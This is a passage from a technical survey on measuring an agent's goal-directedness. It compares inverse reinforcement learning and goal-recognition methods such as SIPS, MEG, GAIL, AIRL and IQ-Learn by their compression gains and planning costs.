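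The comparison with behavioural cloning resembles a compression gain, because a cloned network is a goal-free model. It suggests that restricting the search to policies that suit some reward helps when data are scarce. But the comparison is between returns, and a compression gain would also count the bits needed to describe z. A common rule in minimum description length is to count half of log₂ T bits for each number fitted to T observations. With 50 moves and d = 100, z takes about 280 bits, while encoding the moves by blind guessing takes only 100. With 10,000 moves, z takes about 660 bits and blind guessing takes 20,000, so a good fit can easily save more bits than z adds. For short records, the observer has to describe a reward in words or symbols and compute z from it.

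An even faster method from Pirotta and colleagues takes under five seconds and reaches about 69%. It sets z to the average of B over the demonstrated states, which amounts to rewarding the agent for every state it visited. This spurious goal is good enough for imitation but would not give a compression gain.

All these models rely on the environment behaving as it did during pretraining. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) study changes in friction, motor strength and sensor noise. Earlier remedies needed pretraining data from many versions of the environment, but the new method keeps the pretrained model and chooses the z with the smallest worst-case imitation error across environments within a stated distance of the original. They prove that if every transition probability distribution changes by at most ε, the distribution of visited states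 changes by at most γε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.09 when γ = 0.9 but 0.99 when γ = 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing.

In three simulated environments, the robust method's policies held up much better than the standard method's when the environment changed, and remained competitive when it did not. However, the robust z compresses the recorded moves less well than the best z for that record, because it is chosen to work in other environments too, at some loss of accuracy on the record. An observer who knows how the environment changed would do better to include the change in the planner.

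Forward-backward models treat their input as the full state. Stacking four screens, as in Ms. Pacman, gives them a short memory, but it doesn't represent what an agent believes about things it has not seen.

### Planning only as far as the agent moved

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which needs no pretraining. SIPS saves computation by assuming that the agent plans only a little way ahead. The modeled agent searches until it reaches a randomly drawn limit on the number of states, carries out the partial plan, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. In the main experiments, the limit averaged about 38 states per search. The search is a noisy version of A*, so it sometimes produces bad plans.

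The observer tracks a set of hypotheses, each made of a goal and a partial plan:

1. Draw goals from a prior, with no plans yet.
2. After each observed step, extend a hypothesis's plan with a short search, but only if the plan does not already cover the current step and state.
3. Multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observation.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, drop the weak ones and copy the strong ones. Optionally, propose new goals or replan from the point where a plan went wrong.

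Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which ran value iteration for every goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory, and its average computing time per observed step. The last column shows a version of Bayesian IRL that received the trajectories in advance and concentrated its computation on the states in them.

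| Domain in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (125 states) | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (about 10⁵) | 3 | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words (about 10⁵) | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection (about 10³⁰) | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

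Value iteration easily outperformed SIPS in the small Taxi domain, but it did no better than chance in Doors, Keys & Gems and in Intrusion Detection because it had not converged after 250,000 updates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the last column as a benchmark that nobody could use in practice, since an assistant watching someone act can't know the rest of the trajectory. But an observer who scores a finished record does know it, so the last column is the fairer comparison for that purpose. In that comparison, SIPS was less accurate in all four domains and slower in three, although it was ahead in three of the four after a quarter of the trajectory.

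The noisy planner's model of mistakes could shorten descriptions considerably. Suppose an agent takes ten wrong steps down a dead end. If mistakes are independent and occur at the rate used in the earlier worked example, each wrong step takes five or six bits to describe, and all ten take about 56. If the noisy planner produces that detour once in 64 runs, the whole detour takes 6 bits.

SIPS can give a code length because the average weight of a goal's hypotheses estimates the probability of the observations under that goal. With only ten hypotheses per goal, as in these experiments, the hypotheses can all miss the plan the agent followed. Such estimates make the code too long and the gain too small on average.

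The goals must come from a finite list, and the experiments used deterministic environments. SIPS allows for noise in what the observer sees but assumes that agents see the full state. When the agents in Block Words planned with a cruder heuristic than SIPS assumed, SIPS's accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. It did better with real people, ranking the true goal first in 79% of cases in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words, though only five people took part.

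### Goal recognition with classical planners

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed in 2009 and 2010 that an observer can recognise goals with an ordinary planner for deterministic problems. Their probabilistic method calls the planner twice per goal, once for the best plan that includes the observed actions and once for the best plan that does not. If including the actions makes the plan little or no worse, the actions fit the goal. Intrusion Detection, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took from this work, has 20 goals, so the method makes 40 calls. Each call looks for only one plan, so the planner never has to visit all 10³⁰ states.

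The method turns the difference in cost into a probability, but these probabilities do not give valid code lengths. If four routes to a goal are equally short, the shortest plan that departs from any one of them is just as short, so each route gets a probability of one half. The four probabilities sum to 2, and the Kraft inequality allows no more than 1. An observer can still use the probabilities to rank goals, then score the best goals with a planner that gives a probability for each action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that methods of this kind assume the goal is always achievable, so they cannot recognise the goal of an agent that has made an irreversible mistake, such as using its only key on the wrong door.

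Landmark methods avoid most of the planner calls. A landmark is a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point, such as holding the key to the only door. The observer finds the landmarks for each goal in advance, usually by analysing a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything, and then counts how many the agent has achieved. Vered, Pereira and colleagues described an online version in 2018. The count is quick to update, but it is not a probability, and it does little to distinguish between goals on open floor, where the only landmarks may be the start and the goal. Both approaches need a list of goals, and their basic forms assume that the agent knows the full state.

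### Guessing the goal directly

A network can also learn to infer a goal directly from a trajectory. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained one on 2,040 simulated walks by 15 agents among 24 destinations. Each agent had fixed preferences and sometimes wrongly believed that certain destinations were closed. The network first estimates the agent's preferences and beliefs from its earlier walks, then combines them with the current path to predict the destination.

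Halfway along the path, the network picked the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 4% for chance. Its accuracy was the same for agents that were not in its training data, and 34% for agents from training with new patterns of false belief. A Bayesian method that used the agents' rule for choosing routes scored about 35% at the same point. With the whole path visible, the Bayesian method reached 93% and the network 56%. Doering and colleagues attribute part of the network's shortfall to averaging over all the steps of the path, which reduces the weight of the last step.

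This is the only method covered here that is designed to recover false beliefs, but it recovers them poorly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 33% for closed destinations. Training also needed the true preferences, beliefs and goals of every simulated agent, which nobody has for real agents. The simulated agents' beliefs stayed fixed during each walk, so the experiment did not test agents that learn as they go.

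The network's output is the probability of a goal given the path, while a code length needs the probability of the path given the goal. Bayes' rule connects them:

> P(path | goal) = P(goal | path) × P(path) / P(goal)

P(path) cancels when the observer compares two goals for the same path, so the observer can estimate how many bits shorter the description is under one goal than the other. But the network does not supply P(path), and without it the observer can't compare either goal with a goal-free model. The 24 probabilities also sum to 1 whatever the input, so the network predicts a destination even for a random wanderer.

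The observer can still score only the guessed goal, which takes one solve instead of 24, though the guess may be wrong. This would save far more solves for a class such as the 2⁴⁰ sets of goal cells, but a network with one output per goal cannot cover a class that large.

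## Does searching for the reward by gradient reduce the planning?

An observer who uses guided sampling has to plan for each changed reward to find out whether the change helped. With a gradient, one planning solve is enough to work out how to improve every part of the reward at once, so a search with 1,000 updates needs about 1,000 solves, however many adjustable numbers the reward contains. In the 40-cell grid, those solves take about 32 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 years for trying every set of goal cells. But each update still requires a full solve, so 1,000 updates would take more than 10 million years in the grid with ten movable objects.

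### The best soft-optimal prediction

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from MacDermott and colleagues, is the measure closest to a compression score that researchers have computed this way. It starts from a candidate reward, which they call a utility function. For each level of expected return that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that still earns that much on average. This gives a family of models that all pursue the same goal with different degrees of competence. In an MDP, every member of the family is a soft-optimal policy, and only the rationality parameter β varies. The score is

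> MEG(π, R) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln 1/A ) ]

where π is the observed policy, π_β is the soft-optimal policy for R, A is the number of actions, and E_π averages over the agent's trajectories. MEG is therefore the number of nats that the best soft-optimal model saves compared with blind guessing.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A soft-optimal mouse walks towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choice is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting each direction with probability 0.5 gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits per trial. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

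Choosing the best β makes the score independent of the reward's scale. If the observer doubles the reward, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. With β fixed at 1, doubling the reward would raise the average log-probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although its goal has not changed. β can also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark agents that do worse than chance.

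A goal-free rule, "four times in five, go to the side where the cheese is", predicts the first mouse equally well. The mouse's compression gain is therefore about zero, even though its MEG is positive.

### Soft value iteration

To find π_β, MacDermott and colleagues use soft value iteration, which Brian Ziebart developed for inverse reinforcement learning. It works backwards from the last time step:

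> Qₜ(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (1/β) ln Σ_b exp(β Qₜ₊₁(s′, b))

The policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Qₜ(s, a)). Ordinary value iteration uses the largest Qₜ₊₁ in place of the logarithm. Kang shows that for β = 1 the logarithm exceeds the largest value by at most ln A, and for other positive β the bound is (ln A)/β. So the two methods nearly agree when β is large. When β is small, a state with several good continuations is worth more than a state with only one.

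Soft value iteration needs about as much computation as ordinary value iteration. For 50 moves in the 40-cell grid, it takes 50 passes of 320 operations each, or 16,000 operations, plus the computation of the exponentials.

The slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to β has a simple form:

> slope = agent's expected return − model's expected return

The observer raises β if the agent earns more than the model and lowers it if the agent earns less. The mouse earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per trial. At β = 0 the model chooses at random and earns nothing on average, so a step of size 1 moves β to 0.6. The next two steps bring it to 0.66 and 0.68, and it converges to 0.69. This search cannot get stuck, because the accuracy is a concave function of β with only one peak. But every new β requires new soft values, so even a single named reward takes several solves.

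### Searching for an unknown reward

When the observer doesn't know the reward, it becomes a function with adjustable parameters θ. MacDermott and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. Run soft value iteration for the current θ and β.
2. Work out what the resulting model policy would do in the environment.
3. Adjust β as before.
4. Adjust θ in the direction E_π[∇R] − E_π_β[∇R], where each term adds up, over a trajectory, how much the reward would change with each parameter.

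If θ contains one number per cell, the fourth step compares how often the agent and the model visit each cell. The observer raises the reward of cells the agent visits more often than the model does, and lowers the reward of cells it visits less often. One solve gives a correction for all 40 cells. If the reward is a neural network, the same differences determine how to change its weights.

With a neural network, the search can stop at a reward that no small change improves, even when a very different reward would predict better. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the result as a lower bound on the MEG of the whole class. If the observer estimates the soft values by sampling, the bound is only approximate.

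The experiment ran on a personal laptop and used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The search used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a reward to each state. The table gives MEG for the environment's own reward and for the best reward the search found. In the first four rows of the table, the goal gets larger and the policy is optimal for each goal size. The other rows are for epsilon-greedy policies, which sometimes take a random action.

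| Policy in MacDermott and colleagues | Environment's reward | Reward found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
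| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

With a larger goal, many policies do well, so the environment's reward predicts the agent's moves less precisely. The score in the last column stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicts its moves better than the environment's reward does.

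In the first row, the environment's own reward scores 3.5 nats (about 5 bits) higher than the search's average result. A network of this size should be able to represent that reward, so the search probably missed the best reward in its class, even though the grid has only 40 squares.

The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 when ε is 0.1 is surprisingly large. In a typical state with four actions and one best move, an epsilon-greedy planner with the right ε would still keep more than two thirds of the possible saving. The drop probably occurs because soft-optimal agents rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent is as likely to step onto the cliff as to make any other wrong move. These falls greatly reduce the agent's return, and the search lowers β until the model's return is equally low, at which point the model is nearly random. The score of 26.1 in the last column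 suggests that the search found a reward under which such mistakes lose little. That reward predicts the agent well, but it isn't the one the agent was trying to maximise between mistakes.

### Rewards without a description length

MEG excludes rewards that merely copy the behaviour by restricting what a reward may depend on. In CliffWorld, the reward may depend on the state but not on the agent's moves. MEG adds no bits for any permitted reward, however complicated. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty on complex rewards as an alternative.

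Over N recorded episodes, the net saving relative to chance would be N × MEG − L(R). The MEG of 34.3 nats in the first row is about 49 bits per episode. A reward with one of four levels in each of the 40 squares takes 80 bits to describe, so the net saving would become positive after two episodes. If the reward were described by the weights of a network, this would take many more episodes.

If a reward can depend on the agent's own actions, MEG no longer excludes the contrived rewards described earlier. MacDermott and colleagues point out that using MEG to measure how strongly a language model pursues goals about the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

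A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can shorten the planning, but it may make the reward longer. If the agent's decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, then some reward for tomorrow's state predicts those decisions at least as well as any reward for next week's. The observer can therefore stop planning at tomorrow. However, the new reward has to give each of tomorrow's states a value that reflects its usefulness for next week, which could require 4 × 10¹⁷ separate numbers in the grid with ten movable objects. MEG does not include this added length because it counts no bits for the reward.

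MacDermott and colleagues also warn that calculating MEG may be intractable in high dimensions. They add that an observer cannot calculate it from recordings alone, because doing so requires running other policies in the environment. Everitt and colleagues did not use MEG in their tests of language models, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models behave as maximum entropy methods assume.

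### Nested loops since 1987

The economist John Rust used the same two-loop structure in his 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm. An outer loop adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices more probable, and an inner loop solves the planning problem for each new reward. Economists use such models to infer, for example, what workers value by looking at which jobs they choose. The agent in these models always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random part that the observer cannot see.

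Kang proves that, when the payoffs are drawn from one standard distribution, this model gives the same action probabilities as the maximum entropy model. Any record of actions therefore has the same code length under both models, and an observer cannot tell from it whether a soft-optimal agent makes mistakes or has reasons the observer cannot see.

Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 and extended it in 2010 to maximum causal entropy, which handles environments where actions have random outcomes. Both versions use rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In 2015, Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, which allowed much richer rewards but kept the inner planning loop. These methods aim to recover a reward or imitate an expert, whereas MEG uses the fit as the score.

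Starting each solve from the previous solve's values reduces the number of sweeps, but not the number of states in each sweep. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the observer wants values accurate to within 0.001. Starting from an error of 10 takes 88 sweeps. If the last update changed no reward by more than 0.001, the old values are wrong by at most 0.011 for the new reward, and 23 sweeps are enough.

### Starting from the agent's own states

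When there are too many states to list, the inner loop usually becomes reinforcement learning by trial and error. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods can then need a number of interactions proportional to Aᵀ, where A is the number of actions and T the number of steps. If only one sequence of actions leads to the reward, a learner that always begins at the start may have to try nearly every sequence to find it.

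The recorded agent has already found states worth visiting, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner in those states. One of their algorithms begins with the last time step. It places the learner in states that the recorded agent reached at that step and learns what to do there. It then moves back one step at a time, following the policies it has already learned for later steps. Each of the T rounds needs a number of interactions that grows with T³A², so the total grows with T⁴A². With A = 4 actions and T = 20 steps, Aᵀ is about 1.1 trillion, while T⁴A² is about 2.6 million. The second figure leaves out factors for the required accuracy and the sizes of the policy and reward classes.

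The saving weakens the guarantee on performance. An early mistake can take the learner to states the expert never visited, where it has had no practice. The possible loss therefore grows with T² instead of T, so an average error of 0.01 over 100 steps gives a bound of 100 instead of 1. Swamy and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the expert's states with ordinary starts. On simulated control tasks with 25 demonstrations, the mixture found good policies faster than a standard method in four of five environments.

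This shortcut can give a wrong reward a good goal score. Suppose a candidate reward gives 1 for a cell on the agent's path and 10 for a cell in a distant corner. An optimal planner would head for the corner and mispredict the agent. A learner that practises only near the agent's path may never find the corner, so it may predict the agent's moves well. For imitation, Swamy and colleagues need only a learner that does as well as the expert under each reward. An observer can still use the shortcut to find a promising reward, but must then compute the optimal plan for that reward once, without using the agent's states, before counting bits.

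The method also requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is impractical for real robots, and instead adds the expert's recorded steps to the learner's training data. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) does the same and also uses the expert's actions when estimating future values. On four simulated robots, its learner reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.13 to 18 times faster than a maximum entropy baseline. Both methods give the planner information about the observed agent, so a score based on them needs the same final check.

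### Shorter planning on a road network

The largest example comes from route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned drivers' preferences from 110 million recorded trips on a network with 200 million states, each a road segment. Each trip's destination is known, and the reward describes what drivers prefer along the way.

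Soft value iteration normally spreads values outwards from the destination, so it needs at least as many passes as there are segments on the shortest route from the farthest segment. Barnes and colleagues first use Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast shortest-path method, to compute the best route from every segment, then use the results to initialize the soft values. This made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

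Barnes and colleagues also shorten the soft planning. The modeled driver chooses softly for H steps and then follows the single best route to the destination. With H = 10, training was 70% faster than with the full maximum entropy method, and the routes were slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan this way, weighing many options nearby and using a rough plan for the rest. If so, the faster planner is also a better model of the agent and would shorten the code.

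Two other changes use the structure of roads. Barnes and colleagues divide the world into regions and train a separate reward model for each. They also simplify the map, mainly by merging segments where the driver has no choice of route, which made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on the predictions. Training the final model on a large cluster still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. The model exactly matched 50% of driving routes, compared with 43% for a hand-tuned baseline.

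A reward that matches more routes can still give a longer code. In a test on nine cities, a reward with few parameters matched 45.5% of driving routes and had a negative log-likelihood, the code length in nats, of 3.9. A reward with a separate number for each road segment matched 49.3%, but its negative log-likelihood was 26.7. The second model must have given extremely low probabilities to some of the routes it missed.

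Few environments are as easy to plan in as a road map. It is large but small enough to store, turns have predictable results, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best routes quickly. The grid with ten movable objects has about two billion times as many states as the road map.

### One planning step per update

Another approach updates the reward before the inner loop has finished. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, take a single learning step on the soft values after each change to the reward. They change the reward more slowly than the values, so that the policy stays close to the right one for the current reward. They prove that this reaches the maximum-likelihood reward even when neural networks represent both the reward and the values, provided the networks are wide enough. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered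 only linear rewards.

The proven rate is slow. To get within ε of the best reward, the method needs a number of steps proportional to ε⁻⁸, which is 100 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that keeps an inner loop but limits it to k + 2 planning steps at update k. This version needs about ε⁻⁴ updates, so its planning steps also total on the order of ε⁻⁸. By these bounds, merging the loops does not reduce the total number of planning steps.

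In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, the learner does more planning than the theory describes. After each reward update, it continues from its previous networks and practises for ten more episodes. From a single recorded trajectory, it earned 5,075 points on a running robot, where the expert earned 5,098, and 4,920 on a four-legged robot, where the expert earned 5,926. They report these returns but not how well the model predicted the expert's actions.

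Other recent guarantees still assume that the planning problem is solved completely for each candidate reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which versions of an environment to observe an expert in, and need up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. Their analysis covers finite sets of states and rewards that are linear in known features. The function they minimise includes the best achievable value in each version observed so far, so evaluating a reward requires solving a separate planning problem for each one.

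Villin and colleagues also explain why observing one environment leaves part of the reward undetermined. For example, the observer can assign a number to every state and add to each move's reward the new state's number minus the old state's. Along any path, these additions cancel except at the two ends. If the numbers at both ends are zero, a reward for one goal cell and a reward with a different number for every move can predict exactly the same behaviour.

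The gradient is zero in such directions, so the search does not favour the simpler reward. An observer who wants a short description has to add a preference for it. In the model with a separate number for each road segment, Barnes and colleagues penalise the total size of the numbers, which tends to push most of them to zero. The penalty needs no extra planning, but it is only a rough approximation of the number of bits needed to describe the reward.

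## Do inverse methods that skip the repeated planning still measure a goal?

A gradient search needs at least an approximate plan for every reward it tries. Some inverse methods avoid this by improving a reward and a policy together in small steps. Others fit a policy to the recorded behaviour and then calculate a reward that would produce it. These methods work in environments far too large to list every state in a table, but researchers built them to imitate experts or to recover rewards for reuse. To score a goal, the observer also needs to know how much of the fit comes from the reward and how much from the policy trained with it.

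### Training the reward and the policy together

In a deterministic environment, the maximum entropy model assigns probability exp(R(τ))/Z to a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ), where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. With 50 moves in four directions, that sum has about 10³⁰ terms. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) introduced a way to estimate it from samples. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes this kind of training as alternating between updating the reward and improving the policy that generates the samples. The policy only has to find the trajectories that contribute most to the sum, so planning doesn't have to be completed for each reward.

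The code length of a trajectory in nats is ln Z − R(τ). If the policy has not yet found some high-reward trajectories, the estimate of Z is usually too small. The code length is then too short, and the goal appears to explain the behaviour better than it does.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned whether an imitator needs a reward at all. They show that the classic nested methods amount to dual ascent, an optimisation scheme that works well when the inner problem is easy to solve. Here the inner problem is reinforcement learning. Their method, GAIL, instead trains a policy against a discriminator D, a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the recorded agent and not from the policy:

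> min over π, max over D of E_agent[ ln D(s, a) ] + E_π[ ln(1 − D(s, a)) ]

The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the loop, in which the learner runs its policy, adjusts the discriminator by one gradient step, and then changes the policy slightly so that its behavior looks more like the agent's. The policy update is a TRPO step, which limits how far the new policy can move from the old one. The learner never fully solves the planning problem for any reward.

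### Why GAIL's discriminator ends up empty

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is

> D(s, a) = d_agent(s, a) / [ d_agent(s, a) + d_π(s, a) ]

where d is the discounted frequency with which each policy takes action a in state s. If a certain step makes up 30% of the agent's behaviour and 10% of the learner's, D is 0.75 and its log-odds are ln 3, or 1.1. The learner then takes that step more often. Once the frequencies match, D is 0.5 for every step and the log-odds are zero everywhere.

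When training succeeds perfectly, the discriminator is equivalent to a reward of zero, which saves no bits in describing the agent's behavior. A discriminator from an earlier stage scores some steps higher than others, but those scores reflect how the agent differs from a half-trained learner, and they change as the learner improves. Zhang and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs for GAIL show only that the learned policy becomes indistinguishable from the expert's, not that the expert's reward can be recovered.

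### What AIRL recovers

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the alternating updates but builds the current policy's own probabilities into the discriminator:

> D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [ exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) ]

The policy receives ln D − ln(1 − D) as its reward, which equals f − ln π(a | s). At the ideal end of training, D is again 0.5 everywhere and so carries no information, but now this value implies that f = ln π(a | s), the log-probability of each action the agent might take.

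Those log-probabilities are still not a goal. Fu and colleagues say that an unrestricted f can simply encourage the learner to mimic the expert, and that it fails when the environment changes. They therefore split it into two parts:

> f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

g is meant to be the reward and h the value of each state. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the environment is decomposable. Kang adds that training must reach its exact optimum, and shows that the ambiguity can return if any of these conditions fails. The wind in the CliffWorld experiment would violate the requirement that transitions be deterministic.

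Suppose two cells of a grid are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one move from the same cell. The environment is decomposable if these links connect all the cells. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard and every move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell, the links only join cells of the same colour, so the environment is not decomposable. With γ = 0.9, an observer could add 1 to the reward of every black cell and −0.9 to that of every white cell without changing the agent's behaviour, because the agent has to alternate between colours. But if someone later lets the agent wait, a planner using this reward may stay on a black cell forever. Allowing the agent to stay in place, for instance by walking into a wall, links the two colours and removes this ambiguity in the reward.

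The transfer experiments test whether g captures something more general than the agent's policy. Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, then used it to train a new policy in another with substantially different dynamics. State-only rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored the ambiguity failed. On ordinary imitation, AIRL did about as well as GAIL. In a test with 16 states and four actions, it also recovered the true reward.

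More recent work is less favourable. Kang (2026) lists the usual problems of adversarial training: training may fail to converge, cover only some of the expert's behaviour, or settle at a poor solution. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AIRL's rewards with the true ones in six environments. The average correlation was 0.66, but in a simulated kitchen it was only 0.44.

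### Every policy is soft-optimal for some reward

The trouble with unrestricted rewards is more basic than unstable training. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any bounded function V that assigns a number to each state. Define

> Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s)
>
> r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Then π is the soft-optimal policy for r, with β = 1. The soft value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over the actions, which equals V(s) because the probabilities in π sum to 1. The second line is therefore the equation that soft value iteration solves for r, and Q is its only bounded solution. The soft-optimal probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which equals π(a | s).

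This argument does not require the policy to have a goal. Consider a device that makes the move in its table with probability 0.97 and each of three other moves with probability 0.01. Setting V to zero gives a reward of −0.03 for the move in the table and −4.6 for any other move, and the device is perfectly soft-optimal for this reward. Because every state is then equally valuable, the planner can recover the policy from the reward without looking ahead.

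A perfect fit with unrestricted state-action rewards is therefore no evidence of a goal, because the reward contains the policy. Ho and Ermon prove a closely related result. They show that if every cost function is allowed and none is penalized, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning exactly reproduces how often the expert takes each action in each state. This is a success for imitation, but the result also holds when the "expert" is a wall-follower or a random walker.

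In the 40-cell grid with four actions, a state-action reward has 160 numbers, which encode the policy and a value V for each cell. The policy accounts for 120 of them, since the four probabilities in each cell must sum to 1. The other 40 are the values V, which the observer may choose freely. Kang, citing Magnac and Thesmar, shows that any two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ only in the choice of V.

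### Reading the reward off the behaviour

Several methods use this relation directly and differ mainly in how they choose V. The oldest is the conditional choice probability method, published by the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller in 1993. It starts from the observed frequency of each action in each state. The difference in value between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so if an agent moves four times as often as it waits, moving is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to it than waiting.

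To fix the remaining number for each state, the economist names an anchor action whose reward is already known. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero, then

> V(s) = γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) × V(s′) − ln π(a₀ | s)

This equation has no maximum over actions, so solving it takes no planning. Suppose the anchor action is waiting, which leaves the state unchanged and has a probability of 0.2. If γ = 0.9, then V = −ln 0.2 / 0.1 ≈ 16.1. The observer can then calculate every reward from the formulas above.

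In large environments, the observer can estimate V at a single state by simulating the agent repeatedly taking the anchor action. This avoids a table of all states but requires a model of the environment. Kang explains that estimating this model from data becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows, so the difficulty moves from computation to data.

The anchor removes the ambiguity in V but doesn't test for a goal. With waiting as a fifth action, the 40-cell grid has 160 unknown rewards and 160 free probabilities in the policy. Each policy corresponds to exactly one set of rewards, so the calculation converts one table into another of the same size.

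*IQ-Learn* (2021) does the same with a neural network. It proves that, for a fixed policy, soft action values and rewards correspond one to one, and it therefore searches over action values alone. Kang writes the objective as

> E_agent[ r(s, a) ] − (1 − γ) × E[ V(s₀) ] − penalty on r

where s₀ is the starting state. Kang shows that the first two terms together equal the average log-probability of the recorded actions under the fitted policy. Without the penalty, then, IQ-Learn finds the policy that gives the recorded actions the shortest code, with no preference for policies that pursue something. It is fitting a goal-free model and expressing the result as a reward.

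The penalty favours a reward spread along the path, whereas a compression score would favour a reward at one goal cell, which is shorter to describe. A typical penalty is a quarter of the squared reward at each step, so ten rewards of 0.1 are penalised a tenth as much as a single reward of 1.

Zhang and colleagues say IQ-Learn's implicit reward is not very accurate, because training does not strictly enforce the Bellman equation that links values and rewards. Kang says the equation holds by construction. Both can be right, because the construction uses the expected value of the next state, but a record usually contains only one next state for each action, and in a random environment its value may be far from the average. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, IQ-Learn's rewards had an average correlation of 0.53 with the true ones, lower than AIRL's.

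### A method without a loop

Chen and colleagues' own method, LFIRL, trains each component once and in order. It is designed for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints:

1. Train a diffusion policy on the recorded actions. Such a policy generates an action by gradually removing noise, and in learning to do so it estimates which small changes would make an action more probable.
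2. Fit action values Q whose slope matches those directions, and require recorded actions to score higher than slightly altered ones. Then fit the soft value V of each state.
3. Add an offset to the values in each state, because the slopes show how actions compare within a state but not how states compare with each other. The offset keeps the implied rewards small and the value of final states at zero.
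4. Calculate the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′) and fit a network to it.

These steps follow the derivation closely. The diffusion policy supplies ln π, the offset chooses V, and the reward follows by subtraction.

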